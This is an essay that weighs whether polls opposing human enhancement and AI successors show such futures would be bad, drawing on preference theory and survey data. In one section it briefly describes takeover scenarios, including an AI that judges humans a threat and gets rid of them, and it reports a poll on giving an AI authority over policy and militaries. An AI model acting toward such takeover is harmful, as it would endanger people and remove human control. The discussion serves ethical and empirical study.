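# Are human preferences a reliable guide to the value of humanity's future? Public opposition to enhancement and AI successors

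## Preferences, value and the futures in question

Human enhancement and artificial intelligence could both lead to a civilisation run by beings very different from the people alive now. Enhancement means using technology, such as drugs, gene editing or brain implants, to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond the normal healthy range. Artificial intelligence could lead further, to digital minds, which are computer systems with experiences of their own, if such systems are possible. They could live alongside biological humans or replace them. The successors of present-day humans are whichever beings, enhanced or artificial, end up in control of civilisation.

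Most people surveyed about an AI-run future dislike the idea. In a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults, 67% viewed it negatively, as Teslo reported in *Building an unpopular world* (2026). Whether this opposition shows that such a future would be bad is less clear. The respondents may have recognized that it would be. Or it might be good, even though nobody would be entitled to impose it on them. Or they may be rejecting something they cannot picture, in which case their answers are weak evidence about its value.

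### What a preference can do

On one view, a preference can make an outcome good, because being well off consists in getting what one wants. A future that nobody wants would then be bad because nobody wants it. Most defenders of this view count idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if fully informed, consistent and given time to reflect.

A preference can also be evidence that something is valuable without making it valuable. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes the view that satisfying a preference constitutes welfare from the view that it merely provides evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) took the second view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

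Finally, preferences can matter because the people who hold them have a right to decide. The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, notes that a democratic government might satisfy preferences simply because it ought to enact the will of the people. A government with only that aim would not need to show that preferences track well-being.

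A preference can make an option better for someone, be evidence that it is better, or give someone the right to decide, and it can do some of these without the others. In one hospital case, a surgeon offers a patient an operation that would give her ten more healthy years, and she refuses because she does not believe the figures. Few would say that her refusal makes ten healthy years bad for her, and because it rests on a mistake, it is poor evidence that the operation would harm her. The surgeon still may not operate. Her sister, a nurse who has watched hundreds of these operations, wants her to accept. The sister's preference is good evidence that the operation would help, but it does not give the sister the right to decide. If the surgeon could leave the scar on either side and the patient preferred the left, her preference would probably be all that made the left better.

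On Hausman's account, as Hersch describes it, a choice counts as evidence of what is good for the chooser only if she has true beliefs about the alternatives, judges competently what is good for her, and aims at her own good. A woman who meets all three conditions will not drink a glass of something that she knows contains arsenic. If any condition fails, she may drink it. In Hersch's cases, she has never heard of arsenic, she is in despair, or she drinks knowingly because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned.

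That woman's choice may be an excellent guide to something else she cares about, even though it is no guide to her own well-being. Preferences about humanity's future are mostly like this, since a question about the year 2500 hardly concerns the respondent's own life. Hausman's conditions therefore need adjusting. The respondent needs true beliefs about what the future in question would contain. She also needs to be a competent judge of what makes a future good, which is harder than judging what is good for herself. Finally, her answer has to express that judgment rather than, say, a dislike of technology companies.

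If the conditions fail, the remaining reasons to follow preferences depend on the role one has in mind for them. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare, though he allows that rights and justice also bear on policy. Someone who thinks people have a right to settle their own future would say that the most important reason to follow their preferences remains.

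### The futures that people run together

Respondents who support therapy but oppose enhancement could be drawing the line between them in any of several places. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* defines therapy as fixing something that has gone wrong, and enhancement as improving an organism beyond its normal healthy state. The same procedure can be either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), ankle surgery is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Vaccines are hard to classify because they can raise healthy people's resistance to disease above the normal level, yet most people regard them as ordinary medicine.

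The philosopher Nicholas Agar separates moderate from radical enhancement. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes moderate enhancement as staying within the extremes of human experience and radical enhancement as going well beyond what is normal or possible for human beings. A pill that gave an ordinary person the memory of the best living memoriser would be moderate, while a lifespan of a thousand years would be radical. Agar broadly favours enhancement but does not accept every radical form of it, so a yes-or-no question about "enhancement" could not capture his view.

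Mind uploading would transfer a person's mind to a computer and leave the body behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers call this radical enhancement too. They are right if the resulting program is still the person, who would then have a new kind of body. If the program is only a copy, or experiences nothing, then the person has died, and uploading leads to replacement, a future in which artificial minds take the place of biological humans.

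Digital minds could coexist with humans without replacing them. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, participants assumed that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040. Their median estimate was that ten years later, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist. A large minority of humans might therefore not believe in digital minds in the early years of coexistence.

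AI could replace humanity in very different ways. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, two of which end with AI in place of humanity. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. In "Descendants", AIs give humans a graceful exit, and people come to regard the AIs roughly as parents regard a child who has outdone them. The first involves mass killing, while the second may involve no unwilling deaths, only generations that hand over more of their work and decisions and have fewer children. The gentler story depends heavily on consent, but the generation that begins a handover cannot consent for the one that completes it. Replacement could also come through a slow decline that involves no killing but that nobody chose or consented to at any stage.

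Futures that are alike in other respects can still differ in what the successors are like. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts a galaxy of robots and cyborgs who make art, argue about philosophy and remember their human forebears fondly with a galaxy that a single unconscious machine has converted into paperclips. Both would count as "AI replaces humanity" on a questionnaire. Similarly, a respondent who rejects "an AI-run future" might be thinking of Conquerors, or of Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, in which an AI enforces strict rules and most people approve.

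### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's real choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest version, in which a person counts X as at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y.

Economists have tended to trust what people choose over what they say, with some reason. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a systematic review of 159 comparisons, found that people said they would pay, on average, 3.2 times what they actually paid. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that telling respondents their answers would have consequences helped reduce the gap. Respondents to a poll about the distant future have little reason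 to believe their answers will have consequences.

People have no revealed preferences about the fate of a civilisation, however, because no individual ever chooses it. If humanity as a whole makes the choice, it will probably do so only once, so observers could not infer an ordering from repeated choices, and by the time they could record the choice, it would be too late for the record to guide it. The choices that people do make, such as using a chatbot or taking a job at an AI company, have too many other explanations to show which future they prefer.

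People can still have preferences about these futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a somewhat similar example of a preference without a possible choice, which is a preference among configurations of Paradise. Since choices can't reveal such preferences, we have to ask people about them.

Environmental economists reached the same position over oil spills. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had to decide how to value damage to places that people care about but never visit. Arrow, Solow and colleagues observed in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) that such values leave no "behavioral trails". Only surveys could measure them, and nothing outside the surveys could confirm the answers.

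The panel looked for partial checks. In one Montana study, researchers asked one group whether it would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and offered another group the chance to give. People were more willing to contribute when the contribution was hypothetical, although the size of the gifts hardly differed. The panel also argued that, without outside confirmation, the least one could ask was that the answers be consistent with each other. They sometimes were not. In another study people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. (The questionnaire had described these as "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds, so respondents may have taken them for nearly the same thing.)

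The panel's problem is worse in surveys about humanity's successors. Researchers can ask people to pay for a real river, but they cannot offer respondents a small, real succession to accept or refuse.

### Reliability as a likelihood ratio

Hausman and McPherson defend preferences as good, if fallible, evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objected that this strategy does not yet fully solve the problem. To go further, we need a measure of how good the evidence is, and medicine has a convenient one.

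The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result in a patient who has the disease, divided by its probability in a patient who does not. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an eye scan that is positive in 60% of people with glaucoma and 3% of people without it, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.03, or 20. A doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. If 2.5% of patients have glaucoma, a positive scan raises a patient's probability of having it to just over a third.

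Now put a future in place of the patient, badness in place of the disease, and rejection by a majority in place of the positive scan:

odds that the future is bad, after a rejection = odds before × P(rejection if bad) / P(rejection if good)

Suppose a majority rejects 9 in 10 bad futures and 6 in 10 good ones. It is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to reject a bad future as a good one. Someone who began with even odds (1 to 1) that a future is bad would move to odds of 1.5 to 1 after learning that the majority rejects it. That is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. The table also gives results for two other publics, and for a starting point at which the future is probably good.

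| Bad futures rejected | Good futures rejected | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bad after a rejection, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 9 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

All three publics are equally likely to reject a bad future. They differ only in how often they reject good ones, and this difference alone can make a rejection fairly informative or worthless. The fact that people reject terrible futures therefore does not support relying on public opinion unless they also accept some good ones. By the rule of thumb that Parikh and colleagues give to clinicians, a ratio of 1.5 indicates a minimal increase in likelihood, and even 4.5 indicates a small one. A large increase requires a ratio above 10, which the public would reach only by rejecting fewer than 9 in 100 good futures.

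When a public rejects most futures, its approval can be stronger evidence than its rejection. The public in the top row accepts 1 in 10 bad futures and 4 in 10 good ones, so it is four times as likely to approve of a future if that future is good. Its approval would therefore raise the probability that a future is good from 50% to 80%.

The calculation treats the majority's answer as a single piece of evidence. Treating each person's answer as independent evidence would give a very different result. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently rejects a bad future with probability 0.55 and a good one with probability 0.45, which is barely better than chance. If 600 of them reject some future, the likelihood ratio is (0.55 / 0.45)^200, or more than 10^17. Nobody should read a 60% majority that way, because people do not form their opinions independently. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the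 example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 and adds no evidence. If most respondents took their picture of intelligent machines from the same few films, a poll of 2,000 people might provide little more evidence than a poll of 20.

The rates in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. A doctor can check a scan against a fuller diagnosis, but we have no set of futures already known to be good or bad against which to check people's preferences. Hausman addresses the same difficulty about welfare by starting from platitudes, claims like "illness makes people worse off" that need no theory behind them. On Hersch's reading, Hausman checks whether people choose well in cases that the platitudes settle, and then extends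 the same trust to similar cases that they do not settle. Hersch objects that other measures, such as life expectancy or reported life satisfaction, can pass the same check, and that where they favour a different policy from people's preferences, the platitudes give no reason to follow the preferences. The method is also hard to apply to humanity's successors, because they may not be similar enough to the settled cases. Hersch's examples of unsettled cases, the fabric of school uniforms and compulsory health insurance, are much closer to the platitudes than a civilisation of digital minds is.

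## What people say about enhancement and artificial successors

Pollsters have asked Americans about brain implants and gene-edited babies for a decade, about sentient AI since 2021, and about superhuman AI many times in 2025 and 2026. Majorities oppose most of these things but not all of them, and the exceptions help show how informative the opposition is.

### Enhancement

In March 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 US adults about three technologies: gene editing that would greatly reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease, a brain chip that would sharpen the mind, and synthetic blood that would increase strength and stamina. According to its report, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities*, 68% were worried about the gene editing and 69% about the chip, and 66% did not want the chip for themselves. They split almost evenly on gene editing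 for their own baby, with 48% in favour and 50% against. Fewer people saw an enhancement as an appropriate use of technology when it would bring extreme change.

Pew Research Center returned to the subject in November 2021, surveying 10,260 adults for *AI and Human Enhancement*. 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to speed up information processing would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% took no side. This time 78% did not want a chip themselves. Opinion on gene editing had barely changed, and 49% would not use it for their own baby. At most one in ten had heard "a lot" about any of the technologies, so most of the answers were reactions to a short description.

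People responded much more favorably when Pew described a benefit without mentioning the device. Almost half (47%) were excited about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, which is what the chip was supposed to do. Only 13% said the chip would be good for society. Those questions measure different attitudes, so we can't attribute the whole gap to mentioning the chip, but it does suggest that many people object more to the implant than to faster thinking. Consistent with this, 59% would find the chip more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off, and 53% if it did not require surgery.

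Answers about longer lives vary just as much. In 2013, when Pew asked about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, 56% said they would not want them, and 51% thought they would be bad for society. In 2021, Pew asked how people would feel about slowing ageing so that the average person lived decades longer, and 41% were excited while 29% were concerned. Opinion may have softened in those eight years, but it seems at least as likely that people respond more favourably when asked about their feelings than when asked about a treatment and a specific age.

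The purpose of a technology affects public support more than any of these factors. In the 2021 survey, 77% favoured brain chips that would allow paralysed people more movement, and 71% favoured gene editing to treat a condition a person already has, but 74% opposed gene editing to make a baby more attractive. Pew found a similar pattern abroad when it surveyed 20 publics in 2019 and 2020. A median of 70% thought gene editing was appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, compared with 14% for making the baby more intelligent. People who answer this way generally accept biotechnology for therapy and reject it for enhancement.

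Whether that line tracks anything valuable depends on why people draw it there, and Pew's respondents had several reasons. Of all respondents, 63% said widespread brain chips would be "meddling with nature", compared with 81% of the highly religious and half of the least religious. Six in ten expected that most people would feel pressure to get an implant once implants were common, which is a worry more about freedom than about enhanced minds. Only 24% expected the chips to improve people's judgment, while 42% expected no difference and 31% expected worse judgment. If someone rejects brain chips because she thinks they won't make anyone wiser, we don't yet know what she would think of chips that did.

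Pew carried out these surveys before Neuralink put its first implant into a person in 2024, so they are now historical. There seems to be little newer work on enhancement, and it comes mostly from outside the United States and mostly concerns embryos. In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) gave 1,438 Singaporeans a questionnaire adapted from an American one and focused on genetic technologies that might improve a child's educational outcomes. Singaporeans were more willing than Americans to accept and use these technologies, and they found screening embryos more acceptable than editing them. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, 55% of a sample of Muslim undergraduates disagreed with such screening and 21% agreed.

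In South Africa, researchers gave a diverse group balanced information and time to deliberate. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes overwhelming support afterwards for heritable editing to prevent serious inherited conditions, if it was safe and effective. The students and the South African group were not national samples, so their views can be compared only loosely with the American figures. Still, they give some reason not to treat those figures as humanity's preferences.

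### Sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. It asks samples designed to match the US census how far they agree with short statements. In 2021, 58% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, 63% a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. The highest figures the institute has published for 2023 are 70%, 71% and 72% respectively. In 2023, 59% also opposed uploading human minds to computers.

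AI-enhanced humans drew at least as much opposition as sentient machines did. This counts against the hope that the public will see enhancement as a gentler alternative to replacement because it preserves the person. It also seems to conflict with the 77% who would give brain chips to paralysed people. The most likely explanation is that the AIMS statements use labels such as "robot-human hybrid" without giving a purpose for the enhancement, so respondents have to imagine one, and they probably do not think of a paralysed patient.

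The published 2023 figures for support for the ban on sentient AI range from 62% to 70%. The institute ran two surveys that year, its regular wave and a supplement about newer AI systems, and two samples can easily differ by a few points. The figures also depend on how "no opinion" responses are counted. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) excludes them when comparing the waves. If 62 people in 100 agree and 12 have no opinion, support is 62% of everyone and 70% of those with an opinion. Either difference could explain the whole gap. Pauketat and colleagues use the 62% figure and do not reconcile it with the higher one.

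The trend depends on which figure is used for 2023. Pauketat and colleagues give 58% for 2021, 62% for 2023 and 66% for late 2024, which looks like a steady rise. Using 70% for 2023 would instead show a jump after ChatGPT and then a decline. Each wave surveyed about a thousand people, so a four-point change is close to what chance alone could produce, and only the rise over the full three years is reasonably secure. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), the institute ran another wave in 2025, but the summary does not give the results.

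The 2024 wave surveyed 1,099 adults recruited mainly through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 adults from Prolific, an online platform that supplies participants for much of the academic research on digital minds. Only 57% of the Prolific sample supported the ban, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific users were more liberal, less religious and far more familiar with AI. Of the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. But the researchers mostly could not explain the differences between the samples with such characteristics. Studies that rely on Prolific may therefore understate public opposition, and it is unclear how to correct them.

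The AIMS figures may also be too high, because people tend to agree with statements regardless of content. In the 2023 supplement, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. These shares add up to 108%, which could not happen if people answered consistently.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found opinion much more divided. In May 2024 they put the same questions about AI systems with subjective experience to 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. By subjective experience they meant that a system perceives, feels and otherwise experiences things from its own single point of view. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Government bans were less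 popular, with 31% in favour and 41% against. Among researchers, only 17% thought that developers should never build these systems, and 66% disagreed with bans.

Two surveys of US adults in the same year found 31% and 66% support for a ban on roughly the same technology. Part of the gap arises because Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer as well as "I don't know". But even among people who took a side in their survey, only 43% (31 out of every 72) supported a government ban. Context may explain some of the rest, since a ban looks more drastic next to milder alternatives. Each person in their survey rated seven statements drawn at random from fourteen, and several of the fourteen proposed milder measures, such as starting on safeguards now, which 85% of the public supported.

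The gap between the public and the researchers is harder to dismiss, since both groups answered the same questions. Different expectations about the technology do not explain it, because the median respondent in both groups gave even odds that AI will have subjective experience by 2050. Yet 59% of the public thought such systems would endanger humanity more than AI without subjective experience would, compared with 46% of researchers. Researchers may be less worried because they know more about AI or because they build it for a living.

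### Superhuman AI

Polls about superhuman AI describe a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but they rarely mention whether it has experiences. Five recent polls show how much the results depend on the answer options. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, sponsored two of them and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). The other three are AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which Mousicos covered in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

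| Source | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute | February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
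| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Mousicos | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, US adults | Which of four paces should AI companies adopt? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

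The 64% in the top row combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. The institute reported the two groups separately for "expert-level" AI, a step below superhuman, and 17% said never while 40% said not yet. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of Americans say never to superhuman AI. On these figures, a large minority rejects the technology outright, and most of the remaining opposition is conditional.

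Support for a ban also shrinks when a pollster offers something milder. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported broad approval of a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Three months earlier, only 21% chose a ban when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as an alternative. The two results are compatible, because someone who wants strong rules may well back a bill that goes further than she would like if the alternative appears to be no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

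British opinion looks similar. In a 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of respondents would prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans and 63% would prohibit AI that could repeatedly improve itself (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025).

It is less clear how strongly people hold these views. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while YouGov found only 41% concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. The YouGov question covers more technologies, but the outcome it describes is worse and more certain. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps voters feel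 that they can do nothing about it, or perhaps many of them call extinction "likely" without believing it the way they believe that rents will rise.

The reasons people give for opposing advanced AI are more about danger than about the worth of the successor. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked respondents to rate reasons against developing it, the top ones all involved human extinction, enfeeblement or the concentration of power. But majorities also accepted the expected benefits as good reasons to develop it.

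*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the same ambivalence among 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025. Sixty-six percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% agreed that it will cross boundaries that nobody should cross, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.

### Sympathy for AI, and willingness to be governed by it

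Many of the people who would ban sentient AI also think it would deserve decent treatment. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 68% agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, if these develop the capacity to suffer, and 53% supported campaigns against the exploitation of AIs. Dreksler and colleagues found that more people agreed than disagreed that AI systems with subjective experience should have some legal protection, though few wanted to give them civil or political rights.

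Moral concern for AI is compatible with support for a ban. Someone who expects humans to mistreat sentient machines has good reason to oppose creating them, and this expectation is common. In Britain, YouGov found that 50% expected people to treat an AI with human-like thoughts or feelings poorly, while 15% expected them to treat it well. The two AIMS samples of 2024 are consistent with this reading. The Ipsos respondents showed more moral concern for AI than the Prolific respondents and more support for the ban, but they also saw AI as a greater threat, which may be the simpler explanation. Support for a ban therefore does not show that people think digital minds would be worthless. Some respondents may support it because they care how such minds would be treated.

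A more surprising result comes from a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, sponsored in autumn 2025 by the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% supported and 49% opposed a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. The poll also found that 36% would let the AI determine individual rights, including speech, religion and property, and 35% would put it in control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

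This looks like substantial support for handing civilisation's main decisions to an artificial successor, but it does not seem to come from affection for AI. Young adults are in other respects more worried about AI than older adults. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 57% of those aged 18 to 25 considered AI very risky for society, compared with 44% of those over 65. An Associated Press-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Heartland's explanation, that young voters have given up on existing institutions, is plausible because respondents to the proposal are comparing an unspecified AI with the lawmakers they have.

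Support is much lower when the question is narrower. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone on loans, hiring or parole. The difference may be partly because the Rutgers sample was not limited to young people. But it would be odd to trust AI with the Bill of Rights and not with a loan, and respondents who can picture a loan officer's job are probably giving the more considered answer.

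### The question that is missing

None of these polls isolates what people think of replacement itself. To do that, a pollster would have to tell respondents to assume that the artificial minds have good lives and that nobody dies or gives way unwillingly, then ask whether such a future would be better or worse than one in which humans carry on. No known representative survey does this. Schubert and colleagues have varied how good the future is in experiments about human extinction, and other psychologists have varied mind-uploading scenarios, but these were not national polls about replacement.

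The closest polling evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey of February 2026, in which respondents chose between two visions of the future. In the first, AI serves people and does not replace them; 80% preferred it, and 10% preferred the second. But the first vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and legal accountability for companies. The second offered fast progress, light rules and markets that decide what works, and did not include artificial minds with lives worth living. Someone content with artificial descendants could easily choose the first vision for its privacy rights.

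Most of the other questions measure some mixture of four things. One is risk, the main factor in the questions about safety and survival. In the YouGov poll from Britain, 42% expected a superintelligence to treat people poorly and 15% expected it to treat them well, so most respondents who reject superintelligence are not imagining one that would treat people well.

Another is distrust of the companies involved. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The Bryson Gillette question was specifically about companies building superintelligence, and people might have answered differently about a public laboratory. Fairness matters as well. In the 2026 Future of Life Institute poll, 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly.

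Apart from risk, distrust and unfairness, people may object to the outcome itself, and this objection would bear most directly on whether a successor civilisation would be good. Two existing survey questions come close to measuring it. Eom and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 27% agreed while 50% disagreed. However, the researchers had described AI to respondents with examples like self-driving cars and music recommendations. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March about medical scans, and 81% wanted a human to read them as well as an AI, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Perhaps respondents value human involvement for its own sake. They may also have reasoned that two readers catch more tumours than one, or not believed that the AI would be more accurate.

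The same disbelief could distort answers to a question about replacement. A respondent told that everyone consented and that the artificial minds are happy might still imagine a massacre. Pollsters could reduce this problem by randomly assigning respondents to versions that vary whether people consented and whether the successors are happy or feel nothing, then asking respondents what they had pictured. If the answers hardly differed between versions, either people object to replacement however it happens or they never took in the details, and the follow-up question would help to tell which. If the answers differed a lot, most of the opposition would be to killing, coercion or machines that feel nothing, and we would have a first estimate of how often the public rejects a replacement that might be good.

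## The view that preferences define a good future

A survey can estimate how often the public rejects good futures only if a future can be good even when people reject it. Some philosophers and economists would deny that it can, at least once people's preferences are corrected for ignorance, because they think those preferences determine whether a future is good or bad.

### Why preferences might make an outcome good

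The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that friendship has value only if someone values it. People value it because they want company, support and fun, and friends provide them. Solitary creatures who had no desire for social contact and could not enjoy it would find no intrinsic value in friendship, even if they understood how useful an ally can be.

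The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that people want friends because they understand that friendship is good. Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that friendship is good because people want it. He objected that Scanlon listed good things without explaining what made them good, whereas desires that nearly all humans share would easily explain the list.

Respect for persons gives a further reason to defer to preferences. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a gifted young man called Peter could become either a mathematician or a historian, and he chooses history. An observer might fairly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But it would be inappropriate to say that he chose wrongly because mathematics is more valuable, if Peter does not want to live by that standard. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by someone else's values. He also thought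 nobody had rational grounds for calling their own values the better standard, and he found it hard to imagine what an argument for that would look like.

The political theorist Álvaro de Vita rejects Harsanyi's theory in *Individual preferences and social justice*, but grants that it has an attractive answer to paternalism, since few people would let officials hand out scarce goods according to whose tastes the officials admire.

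The argument looks especially strong for humanity's future, where people disagree about ultimate values. Some think a galaxy of happy digital minds would be wonderful, and others think it would be worthless without humans. If the two sides share no standard, counting what people want may be the only neutral way to decide between them.

But opponents of AI succession may dislike some implications of Harsanyi's account. If our successors did not want friendship or art, then on this account they would lose nothing by lacking them. A human who called their civilisation empty would be judging it by a standard they did not share, much as the observer judged Peter.

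The view also has a problem describing the opposition to replacement. Suppose someone proposed adding a drug to the water supply that would make everyone content with human extinction. Most opponents of replacement would presumably object to the drug too, because they don't think their dislike of extinction is all that makes it bad. They seem to want humanity to continue because they think it is valuable, which is closer to Scanlon's picture. A preference theorist can reply that people now want humanity to continue whether or not they would mind extinction later. I think that reply works only if present preferences outrank the ones the drug would produce, and the theory needs a reason for ranking them that way.

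### Harsanyi's utilitarianism

Harsanyi built these ideas into a theory of what is best for a whole society. A person's utility is a number representing how well her preferences are satisfied. For a society of n people, he took social welfare to be the average:

social welfare = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

He argued for the average with a thought experiment in which you choose between two societies without knowing who you would be in either, and with an equal chance of being anyone. If you are rational, you will choose the society where your expected utility is higher, and with equal chances that is the average utility of its members. A society of three people with utilities of 9, 6 and 0 has an average of 5, so you would choose it over one in which all three have 4.

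The theory needs a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi proposed that we imagine being in each person's position with that person's attitudes, setting our own aside as far as we can. He admitted that people would do this imperfectly, but he thought their answers would usually be similar enough to be useful.

As de Vita notes, Harsanyi left preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. A wish for artificial minds to suffer would presumably also be excluded, if they can suffer.

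### From actual to idealised preferences

Harsanyi thought that welfare economics and ethics should use people's informed preferences rather than their actual ones. A person's informed preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A.

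In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick considered a different correction, which defines a person's good as what she would want if she accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to her. Under this definition, someone who opposes AI successors because she expects them to be cruel would have to reconsider if they were going to be kind. The definition also requires anyone who welcomes AI successors in the abstract to picture specific consequences, such as the last human school closing.

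Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, and the desire counts as rational only if it survives. A fear of robots that fades with exposure would fail this test. Harsanyi objected that an addict's craving might survive even though the addict, having thought it over, wants to be rid of it. Similarly, someone might still feel revulsion at artificial minds after confronting every relevant fact, even though she regards her revulsion as a prejudice. Brandt's test would count the revulsion as rational, while Harsanyi would go by her considered judgment.

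Peter Railton addressed a different problem. A fully informed version of a person may want things that do not suit her as she actually is. He proposed that what is good for her is what her informed self would want her actual self to want. If a woman's informed self loved life as a digital mind, that would not mean uploading was good for her, because her actual self might hate it.

James Griffin held that the desires that matter are those a person forms by appreciating what the desired things are really like, so idealisation can create desires as well as remove them. His example was a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi answered that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, and that he has no informed preference for caviar without one. Most people have not learned to enjoy the company of digital minds. Even if they would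 enjoy it after training, Harsanyi's version gives no reason to provide it before they have been trained.

Harsanyi also discarded what he called spurious preferences, which include compulsions and preferences that people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. Someone in the technology industry might talk themselves into welcoming AI successors this way, and someone outside it into rejecting them.

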